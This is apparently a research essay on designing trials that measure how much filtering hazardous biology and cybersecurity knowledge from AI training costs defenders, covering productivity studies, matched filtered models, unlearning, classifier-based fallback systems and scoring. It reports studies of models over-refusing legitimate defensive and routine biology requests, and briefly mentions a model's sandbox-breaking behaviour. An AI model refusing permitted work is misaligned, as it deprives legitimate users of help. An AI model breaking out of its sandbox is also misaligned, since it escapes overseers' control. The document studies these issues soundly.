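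Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Microsoft's IT administrators also overestimated the time they saved. Bono and Xu estimate that Copilot saved them about 18 minutes on average, but nearly two-thirds of its users thought they had saved more than 20. Defenders' impressions would therefore be a poor measure of the filtering loss, so a trial has to time the work.

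Becker and colleagues think the slowdown had several causes. The developers knew their code very well, and AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. An analyst who has tracked one family of malware for years may be in a similar position. If the assistant doesn't help her with that family, filtering out its hazardous knowledge would not reduce the help she gets there.

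The models in that trial are now old, and newer ones seem to help more. METR (2026) describes a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new developers (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

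METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

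Any trial with a no-AI arm now has this problem, and it will get worse as professionals come to rely on AI. A trial that compares a filtered assistant with its unfiltered version mostly avoids it, because every participant has an assistant for every task.

### Reproducing published research

The largest time saving comes from a small trial of a different kind of expert work, running the code behind a published paper to check whether it gives the published result. AI agents now score close to 100% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of such tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent also speeds up people who do this work. Five people with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each person worked on five papers by hand, with ordinary web search, and on five others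 with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4. The assignment was random, except that every paper had to be attempted at least once by hand and at least once with Codex.

Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent. The estimate is uncertain because only five people took part, and the published standard error implies a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 2.8. The true ratio may be higher, since five of the 25 manual sessions reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did. But the five participants had also co-written the study, so they knew what it was testing and may have hoped for a particular result. The trial had no verified answers to check the work against, so it measured speed but not accuracy.

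The agent did everything after the initial setup in 19 of its 25 sessions. This is closer to delegation than to Copilot's question-and-answer help. When an analyst delegates a whole investigation, a gap in the agent's knowledge could derail it, and she may not have followed the work closely enough to notice.

### The ceiling on the filtering loss

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 70 minutes with it. If filtering removed all of that help, the task would take 100 minutes again, which is 43% longer than 70. If filtering removed a third of the help, the analyst would lose ten of the 30 minutes she had saved, and the task would take 80 minutes, or 14% longer. In general, if AI saves a share *s* of the time and filtering removes a share *f* of that saving, the work takes longer by

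*f* × *s* / (1 − *s*).

The table applies this to the studies above. The one-third share is only an illustration, since nobody has measured *f*.

| Study | Change in time with AI | Slowdown if all the help is lost | Slowdown if a third is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT administrators (Bono and Xu) | −30% | 42% | 14% |
| Live security operations, not randomized (Bono and colleagues) | −30% | 43% | 14% |
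| Developers, early 2025 (Becker and colleagues) | +19% | No help to lose | No help to lose |
| Returning developers, second trial (METR) | −18% | 22% | 7% |
| New developers, second trial (METR) | −4% | 4% | 1% |
| Reproducing papers (Nadgir and colleagues) | −53% | 111% | 37% |

These ceilings are as uncertain as the estimates behind them. For instance, METR's interval for the returning developers extends to a time saving of 38%, which would raise the ceiling from 22% to 61%. Assistants have also improved since most of these studies, so defenders today probably have more to lose.

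The actual loss is probably well below the ceiling, because much of the help in these trials did not depend on hazardous knowledge. Copilot picked out facts from sign-in records. The people reproducing papers said the agent helped them set up the software in all 25 sessions and run the code in 23. A filtered assistant could probably do all of this just as well. None of these trials measured the effect of an assistant's knowledge separately from its ability to work with the material it is given, so they can't show how much of the help would be lost to filtering.

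A small average loss can also include a large loss on particular tasks. If each task takes 70 minutes with the unfiltered assistant and 100 minutes without help, and one task in ten depends entirely on the filtered documents, losing all the help on that task makes it 30 minutes (43%) longer but raises the average by only three minutes (about 4%).

All of these studies concern software, security or data analysis, so they provide little evidence about how much AI helps vaccine researchers or outbreak investigators. The misuse trials with biology experts were too small to set a useful upper limit on how much AI helps them.

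### When a wrong answer is worse than no answer

The ceiling holds only if people with a filtered assistant do at least as well as they would with no AI. Confident wrong answers from an assistant can make them do worse, as Bono's phishing trial shows. The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono introduced errors by changing its verdict on some malicious emails to "not malicious" and attaching a plausible explanation adapted from a harmless email. Each analyst's queue contained one of these altered cases. Among analysts who saw the false verdict, 46% missed the malicious email, compared with 17% of the control group.

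The analysts had some reason to trust the agent, because Bono had told them that its "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time, which was true of the queue they saw. Trusting it helped them on most emails, though it hurt them badly on a few. When the agent correctly cleared a harmless email, 86% of the analysts who saw its verdict also judged the email harmless, compared with 65% of the control group.

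By a rough calculation, the agent's users would do worse than people with no AI if more than about 15% of its clearances were wrong. Bono's scoring gave four points for catching a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Under that scoring, the agent's users gained an average of about 0.21 points for each email it cleared correctly and lost about 1.16 for each it cleared wrongly. In practice the limit is probably lower than 15%, because a missed attack can do far more harm than four wasted investigations.

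The calculation assumes that people keep trusting the agent as its reliability falls. People told about a drop to 85% would probably check more of its verdicts, but nobody can give users of a filtered assistant a similar warning until someone measures how often it is wrong on the filtered subjects. An analyst may also judge the assistant by its answers on ordinary subjects, which filtering doesn't affect, and trust it just as much on the filtered ones.

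Wrong answers can also make a task take longer with an AI assistant than without one. *From Hype to ROI* counts the time for a failed attempt with AI as the time spent on it plus the time needed to redo the work. In the 100-minute example, an analyst who works for 70 minutes with the assistant, discovers that the result is wrong and starts again by hand spends 170 minutes. If this happened on more than 30% of tasks, she would be faster on average without the assistant.

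### How much task times vary

Professional tasks vary widely in length, which limits how small a filtering loss a trial can detect. Bono and colleagues found that the time to resolve a security incident roughly follows a lognormal distribution, in which most tasks are fairly short and a few take very long. Researchers usually analyse the logarithm of such times, so that a few very long tasks do not dominate the result and the effect can be expressed as a percentage.

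Becker and colleagues' first developer trial allows an estimate of the spread. On the log scale, its confidence interval (from 2% to 39% longer) is 0.31 wide, which implies a standard error of 0.079. With 136 tasks in the AI condition and 110 in the other, the standard deviation of the log times must be about

0.079 / √(1/136 + 1/110) ≈ 0.6.

About two-thirds of tasks therefore took between 55% and 180% of the typical time for their forecast length. That spread is much larger than a 14% slowdown, so the difference between two single tasks provides almost no evidence about the assistants.

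The 0.6 is what remains after adjusting for the developers' own forecasts, which correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. By chance, the tasks in the AI condition were slightly harder, so a simple comparison of average times, without the adjustment, gives a slowdown of 34% instead of 19%. Asking each defender to forecast a task's length before random assignment would add very little work to a filtering-loss trial.

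Comparing attempts at the same task can reduce the spread further. Nadgir and colleagues adjusted for differences between papers and between people, and their standard error implies a remaining standard deviation of about 0.3. This figure is much less certain because it comes from only five people and the three-hour limit cut short the longest manual sessions.

Accuracy also varies between participants. In Bono and Xu's control group, the standard deviation of scores was 35% of the average on the sign-in question that asked participants to select every correct option, 43% on similar questions about faulty devices, and 56% on the multiple-choice questions. Bono and Xu attribute the last figure to all-or-nothing marking, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

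## Which assistants should be compared?

The ideal comparison is between a filtered assistant and an unfiltered one with the same design, amount of training and later tuning. If the two also differ in size, age or caution, any of these differences could explain the result.

Matched pairs of filtered and unfiltered models exist, but they aren't as good as the models professionals use. Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as common in production models, but a company that filters has little reason to pay for an unfiltered version it doesn't intend to sell.

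### The *Deep Ignorance* models

The best public pair of language models comes from O'Brien and colleagues. All their models have the same architecture, and each trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in the main phase and 50 billion in a final phase with more instructional and specialist material. Filtering leaves less text, so the filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice to reach the same total. This repetition is a small mismatch, and giving the filtered models less training would be a worse one.

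Their strict filter uses only the list of key terms, while their milder one adds a classifier in the final phase. The classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, cut the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. The team filled the gap with documents that the word list had caught and the classifier had cleared, so that the amount of scientific text stayed about the same. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 processors and used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

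The choice of filter affects what a trial measures. A crude filter removes a lot of harmless science along with the hazardous knowledge, so defenders would lose both. If developers really use crude filters, the trial should count the extra loss. The organisers should therefore pick a filter that a developer would plausibly use.

The filtered models did about as poorly on the proxy questions about bioweapons as models with the best safeguards added after training. But the unfiltered model wasn't good at those questions either. The team stopped training once models reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%, and used the rest of its computing budget for filtering experiments. It also skipped the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A vaccine researcher would get little help from either version, and a trial might find almost no loss from filtering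 for that reason alone.

The models are public, so a trial team could add the conversational training itself. It would have to train both versions on the same examples and check that the examples don't restore hazardous knowledge. Both would still be 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues did not intend to compete with the best of that size.

With any pair of assistants, the loss should be largest when a researcher doesn't know which paper she needs, because a filtered model can still use a paper she pastes into the conversation.

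### Filtered protein models

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered protein models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, all for the same number of steps. The widest of their filters removed all viral proteins and close relatives of those proteins in other organisms, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

The loss grew with model size, so results from a weak pair of models are a poor guide to results from a strong pair. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's average correlation with laboratory measurements of viral mutations rose by 0.196. The filtered model's rose by 0.071, about 36% as much (95% interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, the filtered model improved about 99% as much as the unfiltered one. Filtered models also tended to lose most on the virus families that the unfiltered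 model handled best. If language models behave the same way, the loss will be largest where a professional assistant would have been most useful.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether the two versions were *equivalent* on non-viral proteins, meaning that any difference in prediction error was smaller than a stated margin. The margin was 0.02 units, and the differences stayed within 0.008. The organisers of a defender trial should run the same kind of test on topics that weren't filtered before they recruit anyone. Finding no significant difference would not be enough, because a small test can easily miss a real difference.

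Because protein models can't hold a conversation, a trial could test them as tools for a chat assistant. Every vaccine researcher would get the same assistant, connected to a filtered protein model for some and to the unfiltered one for others. This design would measure a narrower loss, on tasks such as ranking mutations, while using a professional-quality assistant.

### Two versions from one training run

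Maiwald and colleagues mention a technique that confines hazardous knowledge to a small, removable set of parameters, the numerical values that change as a model learns. One training run then yields both versions of the model, with and without that knowledge.

Such a pair would suit a trial because both versions come from a single training run. Separate runs can produce slightly different models even from identical text, because training involves chance. However, deletion also makes the model smaller, and some hazardous knowledge may end up outside the reserved set, while some harmless knowledge may end up inside it. The trial would measure the loss from deletion, which may differ from the loss from filtering. The equivalence test would at least reveal damage to unrelated subjects.

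A team could also train a filtered model on the missing documents. This takes little compute for protein models, but at 650 million parameters the restored models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins. Their error on those proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026 units, while the extra training closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 units on viral proteins. Mixing ordinary text into the extra training might limit the damage. The filtered version should get the same amount of extra training, on ordinary text alone.

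A restored model may still perform worse than one trained on the documents from the start. Earlier researchers retrained Evo 2, a model of genomes, on viral genomes that its developers had left out, and some of its abilities improved. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if those genomes had been included from the start.

### Unlearning and feigned ignorance

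A team that can't get a matched pair might make a good model unlearn the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested one technique for this, circuit breaking, which works much like RMU. Small trained components at several depths of the model scramble its internal signals when it processes hazardous text.

Scrambling can also stop the model from using what the user gives it, which is why O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining circuit breaking with filtering. Filtering alone doesn't stop a model from using hazardous text in the prompt. In a trial, an unlearned assistant might be unable to use a paper that a virologist had pasted in, while a filtered one could, and the trial would overstate the loss. Unlearning can also damage a model's language and unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use one method partly because earlier tests had found both problems. If the unlearning is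 incomplete, the trial would understate the loss because the assistant still has some of the knowledge.

Telling a capable model to act as if it had never read about reverse genetics, for example, is cheaper still. But the model would have to guess what it wouldn't know while having the right answer available. It might give useful hints, or say "I don't know" where a model with a real gap would invent something. The organisers could tell it to invent plausible errors, but they would then be testing their own idea of what ignorance looks like. This substitute is good enough for rehearsing the tasks and the software, though I would not be surprised if people used it for more.

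### Commercial fallback systems

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a more realistic substitute because professionals already use it. Its classifiers check for biology requests that Anthropic considers risky and for harmful output. When a classifier detects either, the system passes the request to a less capable model. At launch, that model was Claude Opus 4.8, and the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They affected biology users much more, because Anthropic had chosen to block almost every biology question until it could build a more precise classifier.

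Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the revision of 7 August. The company rewrote the rules that separate allowed requests from blocked ones, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to patients, students and clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so a vaccine researcher would have noticed little change. Anthropic said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

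Using this system as the filtered arm would mix several effects:

- Opus 5 is weaker at more than biology. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives it 29.0%, against 52.6% for Fable 5.1. A researcher would lose reasoning ability as well as knowledge, which would overstate the filtering loss.
- Opus 5 may still know much of what a filter would remove, which would understate it.
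- The classifier also blocks some harmless requests, because Anthropic built in a safety margin. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task.
- Users can see that a fallback has happened and take more care. A filtered assistant gives no such signal.

Since these effects pull in different directions, nobody could correct the result afterwards.

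The system has kept changing. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, kept the limits on biology research but allowed users to look for software vulnerabilities. It still redirected requests to scan compiled programs, which are often all that a malware analyst has. Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 40% fewer biology blocks and about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1, though the classifiers still block most biology research tasks.

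### Could a vetted-access model be the unfiltered arm?

Anthropic also offers Claude Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable with lighter safeguards. By November 2026, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. OpenAI has a similar programme for selected life-science institutions, whose members get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, though some blocks remain.

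Mythos would be a proper unfiltered arm only if Anthropic also trained a filtered version of the same model. Comparing Mythos with Fable measures the effect of the safeguards, since both have the same knowledge. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the differences in their benchmark scores to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap well within the test's margin of error. The gap was wider for version 5.1 on a coding test, where Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%. Defenders work mainly on subjects the safeguards cover, so the difference would probably be larger for them than on general tests.

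The organisers would also have to ask what Anthropic removed from the two versions' shared training data, because lighter safeguards can't supply knowledge that the model never learned.

### A four-arm design

With a matched pair of assistants, a trial could use four arms: no AI, the filtered assistant, the filtered assistant with reference documents, and the unfiltered counterpart. All participants would have an ordinary search engine with its AI features blocked. The trial would turn off the assistants' own web search, because the filtered assistant could use it to find some of the information in the reference documents.

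In the third arm, the assistant would search a library including the removed documents on the subject and many irrelevant ones. Giving the assistant the exact abstract that contains each answer, as O'Brien and colleagues did, would make the task too easy, because a real product for trusted users would have to find the right document first.

Suppose the trial produced these invented averages:

| Arm | Time per task | Accuracy |
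|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 minutes | 75% |
| Filtered | 80 minutes | 70% |
| Filtered with documents | 78 minutes | 80% |
| Unfiltered | 70 minutes | 82% |

Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it identifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered with filtered | The filtering loss | 10 minutes and 12 points |
| Filtered with no AI | Whether the filtered assistant is worth using | 20 minutes faster, 5 points less accurate |
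| Filtered with documents, with filtered alone | How much the library helps | 2 minutes and 10 points |
| Unfiltered with filtered plus documents | The loss that remains when trusted users get the library | 8 minutes and 2 points |
| Unfiltered with no AI | The whole value of the assistant | 30 minutes and 7 points |

A trial that compared only the filtered and unfiltered assistants would have shown the 12-point loss in accuracy. It would not have shown that analysts with the filtered assistant did worse than analysts with no assistant, or that the library restored most of the lost accuracy but little of the lost time.

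The design also gives an estimate of *f*, the share of an assistant's help that filtering removes. The unfiltered assistant saved defenders 30 minutes, and filtering removed 10 of them, so *f* for time is one-third. The unfiltered assistant raised accuracy by 7 points, and filtering lowered it by 12, so *f* for accuracy is about 170%. A value above 100% means that defenders did worse with the filtered assistant than with no assistant. The ratio is unstable when the assistant helps only a little, so the trial should always report the minutes and points as well.

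The library is the weak point because documents may help anyone, whatever the assistant knows. Even if the third arm did better than the unfiltered one, that would not show that defenders lose nothing from filtering, since an unfiltered assistant with the same library might do better still. The organisers could test this by adding that combination as a fifth arm on some of the tasks. If the library helps both assistants equally, it is useful but is not specifically replacing what the filter removed.

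The no-AI arm will be the hardest to fill, as METR found when software developers refused to work without their AI tools. If money runs short, this arm is the one to shrink or drop, because an AI developer deciding whether to filter can learn most of what it needs from the other three.

### Separating missing knowledge from refusals

Both assistants need the same refusal training, classifiers and instructions, but they may still refuse at different rates. A model that never learned a subject may fail to recognise a dangerous request and try to answer it where the other would decline. The system's logs should therefore record every refusal, block and fallback. Graders who don't know which assistant wrote each reply should also read a sample, because a model can avoid a question by answering vaguely, which the logs won't show.

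Replaying participants' questions after the trial would help to distinguish refusals from missing knowledge. The team would put each question to both assistants again, first with the safeguards on and then with as many as possible switched off. If the filtered assistant declines at first but answers correctly with the safeguards off, the problem was a refusal. If it answers wrongly with the safeguards off and its counterpart answers correctly, the likely cause is missing knowledge. If both are wrong, filtering probably isn't the cause. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so each question needs several runs. Each replay should include the conversation up to that point, since a follow-up question often makes no sense alone.

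### Freezing the versions

A model that changes partway through a trial can ruin the comparison. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had seen a model begin to refuse more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. Paskov and colleagues consider this problem specific to language models, with little precedent in other trials. An update that reaches only one arm biases the comparison. If every arm gets the update at once, the comparison can stay fair, though the result then describes a mixture of versions.

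Fallback systems are especially likely to change during a trial because they have several parts that can change separately. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic changed Fable's main model, its classifiers and the model that receives blocked biology requests. A trial that ran from June to August, as Active Site's did a year earlier, would have included both the switch to Opus 5 and the August revision.

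The organisers need to hold constant everything that can affect an answer: the model, its instructions, the classifiers, any fallback model, the tools and the reference library. With an open-weight model, they can run their own copy. With a commercial model, they need the developer's written promise to keep the version available and unchanged until the last participant finishes, which is close to what the experts proposed. IntuitionLabs, a vendor, advises researchers to record exact model identifiers, times and fallback events. This is sensible but not enough, because the August revision changed how Fable 5 handled biology without changing the model's name.

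Running a fixed set of test questions on each assistant every morning would catch many unannounced changes. Some of the questions should be close to the boundary of what the classifiers block, where small adjustments show first. If an update can't wait, for instance because it closes a security hole, the organisers should pause the trial, apply the update to every arm on the same day, and compare the arms separately before and after it.

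## Which tasks should be set, and how should they be scored?

The choice of tasks largely determines how much loss from filtering the trial will measure. If every task depends on the removed knowledge, the measured loss will be much larger than what defenders experience in an ordinary week, and if none does, the trial will show no loss. The organisers therefore need several kinds of task in known proportions, and an estimate of how often each kind comes up at work.

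Nobody seems to have surveyed which defensive tasks depend on filtered knowledge. The best available guide is research on refusals, which shows where defensive work overlaps with subjects that developers restrict.

### Where defenders meet restricted subjects

The main evidence in security comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 2,390 legitimate requests to AI models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests. That figure includes answers too vague to use, although *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes it as outright refusals only.

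Refusal rates varied by task. Models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing a computer's weak points before an attack), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about finding vulnerabilities, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis (searching a system's records for signs of trouble). They refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Students who said they had permission were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%), perhaps because attackers often make the same claim.

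These figures come from 2024 models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B), so they are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would refuse. The ranking of tasks is also less reliable than it looks. The team sorted requests by keyword and put each in the first category that matched, with log analysis last on the list. A request to search the logs for signs of a breach therefore counted as incident response, which may partly explain why log analysis had no refusals.

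For a filtering-loss trial, the most important question is whether the refusals made the teams perform worse. Campbell and colleagues say in their methods that they correlated each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report the result. The correlation would be hard to interpret anyway. A team in serious trouble probably asks more questions about malware, so it would get more refusals and a lower score even if the refusals did no harm.

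*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that each concealed a hazard. The 16 combinations of model and agent software it tested refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. One routine task asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin. This resembles work on antivenoms, but the word "toxin" may be enough to trigger a refusal.

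In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) sorted 542 questions into three sets: 249 on narrow subjects that could contribute to a catastrophe, 149 on dual-use research, and 144 harmless ones, many of them deliberately close to the boundary. Most of the 52 models they tested answered over 98% of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the first two sets most reliably, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, and most of its mistakes were on subjects near the boundary. This suggests that a trial should include tasks close to dangerous subjects as well as tasks on the subjects themselves.

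### Why refusals don't measure missing knowledge

A model that refuses a request may still have the knowledge to answer it. In Wintermute and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 refused 44% of the routine tasks. The provider's safety filter stopped 40% of the tasks before the model began to reason, and the model itself declined the other 4%.

Refusal rates may be a poor guide to which tasks lose the most from filtering. System hardening had the highest refusal rate in the student competition, but much of the knowledge it requires is in ordinary administration guides, which a hazard filter would be unlikely to remove. Log analysis had no refusals, but an assistant that has never read about an intrusion technique may mistake the technique's traces in a log for normal activity.

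Refusals also change much faster than knowledge. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models some weeks later, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the two restricted sets had risen by 28 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15. A task list based on one month's refusals could be out of date before the trial began.

BioTIER's scoring is also limited because it checks whether an answer contains the kind of substance the user asked for, not whether it is right. A filtered assistant that invented an answer to every harmless question could therefore get full marks. Marshall and colleagues leave measuring the actual burden on legitimate scientists to future work, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses their test, cautions that a high refusal rate gives no information about that burden. Yes-or-no scoring also misses partial help. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026)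 found in *RefusalBench* that nine of 18 leading models often hedged but still helped with the riskiest biological requests.

Refusal studies are useful for listing candidate tasks. To find out which tasks depend on filtered knowledge, the organisers have to look at what the filter removed.

### Three bands of tasks

The trial should draw its tasks from three bands. Core tasks need knowledge that the filter removed, adjacent tasks draw on neighbouring knowledge, and unrelated tasks need neither. These examples show how the bands might look in four kinds of defensive work:

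| Field | Core | Adjacent | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis | Explain how an unfamiliar program hides and how to detect it | Sort programs into known families from reports of their behaviour | Repair a script that renames files |
| Incident response | Reconstruct how an intruder spread through a hospital's network | Decide which machines to disconnect first | Draft a notice asking staff to change their passwords |
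| Diagnostics | Judge whether a mutation in a dangerous virus would make an existing test miss it | Choose control samples for a seasonal influenza test | Work out the cost of a month's supplies |
| Outbreak investigation | Assess whether a cluster of cases has a natural origin | Estimate an incubation period from the dates of known cases | Turn a spreadsheet of cases into a map |

A task's band depends on the filter. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing only their first set from training data and keeping the dual-use set available to verified scientists. Under this narrow filter, most of a vaccine researcher's questions would be adjacent. Many of them would be core under O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter, which is much broader. The organisers should write the answer to each task first, then search the removed documents for the facts in it. If those facts appear mostly in removed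 documents, the task is core.

If the organisers tried every task on both assistants and kept the ones that only the filtered assistant failed, they would exaggerate the loss, because the filtered assistant would have failed some of those tasks by chance. Trying out the tasks is still useful for finding ones that are broken or far too hard, provided the organisers apply the same rule to both assistants' results.

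Core tasks are also likely to be harder than unrelated ones, which makes the bands difficult to compare. Weidener and colleagues handled a similar problem by writing three versions of each of 47 protein design tasks, changing only the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. They also checked that the versions were about the same length. A trial could adapt this by asking an analyst the same questions about three programs, only one of which uses a technique the filter removed. But it can't assign risk according to official lists of organisms, as Weidener and colleagues did, because designing a protein that sticks to a listed toxin may take no more hazardous knowledge than designing one that sticks to a human protein.

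The unrelated tasks repeat the equivalence test that the two models should already have passed, this time with people using them. If people with the filtered assistant take 10% longer to repair a simple script, subtracting that 10% from the slowdown on core tasks would be a poor correction, because general weakness in the model may slow people more on difficult work. The organisers should therefore look for such a mismatch in a small pilot.

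### From the trial's average to the everyday loss

A trial that used only core tasks would measure how much defenders lose when they need the missing knowledge, but the result would overstate their loss in a normal working week, perhaps severely. But a trial that sampled tasks at their everyday rate would include so few core tasks that it would need far more participants. A trial can avoid both problems by including more core tasks than defenders normally meet and correcting for this afterwards.

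If *L* is the average loss in a band and *w* is that band's share of everyday tasks, then

everyday loss = *w*(core) × *L*(core) + *w*(adjacent) × *L*(adjacent) + *w*(unrelated) × *L*(unrelated).

Here is an invented example:

| Band | Time lost per task | Share of trial tasks | Share of everyday tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 12 minutes | 50% | 5% |
| Adjacent | 4 minutes | 30% | 25% |
| Unrelated | 0 minutes | 20% | 70% |

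The unweighted average loss across the trial's tasks is 7.2 minutes. When tasks are weighted by their share of everyday work, the average loss is 1.6 minutes per task, with 0.6 from core tasks and 1.0 from adjacent ones. If the trial had included only core tasks, the average would have been 12 minutes, 7.5 times the weighted figure. Adjacent tasks account for most of the everyday loss in this example because they are five times as common as core tasks, although the loss on each is only a third as large.

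Bono used the same approach in his phishing trial, giving each analyst a larger share of malicious emails than his original collection contained. He recorded times separately for malicious and harmless emails, so he could calculate results for any other share of malicious emails.

To estimate the everyday shares, specialists could sort a few hundred incidents from security teams' records into bands. Laboratories might have to ask staff to keep a diary for two weeks. Campbell and colleagues' refusal rates offer a rough clue, since they imply that only about 5% of the students' requests contained attack words such as "exploit", even though professionals were attacking the students' systems at the time. But a core task can easily be worded without such words, and one task may involve many requests.

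If the trial reports the loss as a percentage slowdown, each type of task should be weighted by its share of working time. Suppose 5% of tasks are core and take three hours each, while the rest take half an hour. Core tasks then take up 24% of working time, but weighting by the number of tasks would give them a weight of only 5%.

The scoring should reflect how much a task matters as well as how often it comes up, because a rare task may be the one that stops an epidemic. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, estimate the defensive value of a request from how often legitimate users make it and how much a good answer would improve security. A trial could weight tasks by both to calculate a second average. The ratings would be expert judgements, as Linder and colleagues say of their own, so the organisers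 should fix them before seeing any results. They should also publish the loss for each band separately, so that organisations with different mixes of work, such as a malware analysis firm and a hospital's IT department, can apply their own weights.

### Defining speed, accuracy and completeness

Speed is measured as the time from opening a task to submitting the final answer, excluding breaks. Every task needs a time limit, and some people will reach it without finishing. Statisticians call these people's times censored, meaning that the true time is unknown but longer than the limit.

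Leaving out unfinished tasks can reverse the result. Suppose five analysts with the unfiltered counterpart finish in 50, 60, 70, 80 and 110 minutes, an average of 74. Of five similar analysts with the filtered assistant, four finish in 50, 60, 70 and 80 minutes, and the fifth is still working at the two-hour limit. If the team drops the unfinished task, the filtered group averages 65 minutes and appears nine minutes faster. Counting that task as 120 minutes is better but still understates how long it would take. The usual solution is survival analysis, which compares the share of people still working at each minute and so uses the fact that the fifth analyst had not finished after two hours.

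*ABC-Bench (2026)*, a test of AI agents on biology tasks, left two incomplete human submissions out of its analysis. That may be harmless when the human scores serve only as a benchmark, but a filtering-loss trial could lose much of its evidence by excluding incomplete work. Removing low scorers poses the same problem. Bono excluded 13 participants who scored below 40%, because they would have done better by guessing. He reports that this didn't affect his qualitative results, but in a trial of wrong answers the lowest scorers may be the people the assistant misled most.

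If someone gives up after 40 minutes, the trial should count them as unfinished at the full time limit rather than at 40 minutes. Survival analysis normally assumes that people who leave early would have finished at about the same rate as those who stayed, which is unlikely for someone who is stuck.

Accuracy is scored as the share of a defender's claims that are right, and completeness as the share of the findings in the answer key that she reports. Computer scientists call these precision and recall, and they can differ widely. Bono's control group caught 79% of the malicious emails, but only 42% of the emails it flagged were malicious.

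### Scoring an incident report

Suppose an intruder has broken into a hospital's network. Each analyst gets the saved logs, a copy of a suspicious program and two hours to write a report. The answer key has ten findings: how the intruder got in, which account they used, the four infected machines, where the program hides, how it survives a restart, whether patient records left the network, and what to do first to contain the attack.

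Three invented reports would score as follows:

| Report | Assistant | Time | Claims made | Claims right | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unfiltered | 90 minutes | 10 | 9 | 90% | 90% |
| B | Filtered | 55 minutes | 8 | 4 | 50% | 40% |
| C | Filtered | Unfinished at 120 minutes | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% |

Analyst A names one wrong machine and gets everything else right. Analyst B asks the filtered assistant where the program hides, and it fluently but wrongly describes an ordinary file on the disk. B looks for that file, finds it on two machines and recommends deleting it. She correctly identifies the entry point, the account and those two machines, but her other four claims are wrong, and the intruder's program is still running in memory. Analyst C gets the same answer, can't confirm it in the logs and keeps looking. When her time runs out, she has identified the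 entry point, the account and three machines, and marked the rest as unresolved.

B is the fastest of the three and C is the most accurate, so a trial that measured only speed or only accuracy would favour an analyst with the filtered assistant. A scores highest on completeness, and B and C score similarly. But a colleague taking over from C would know from the report what is left to do, while one taking over from B would believe the incident was finished.

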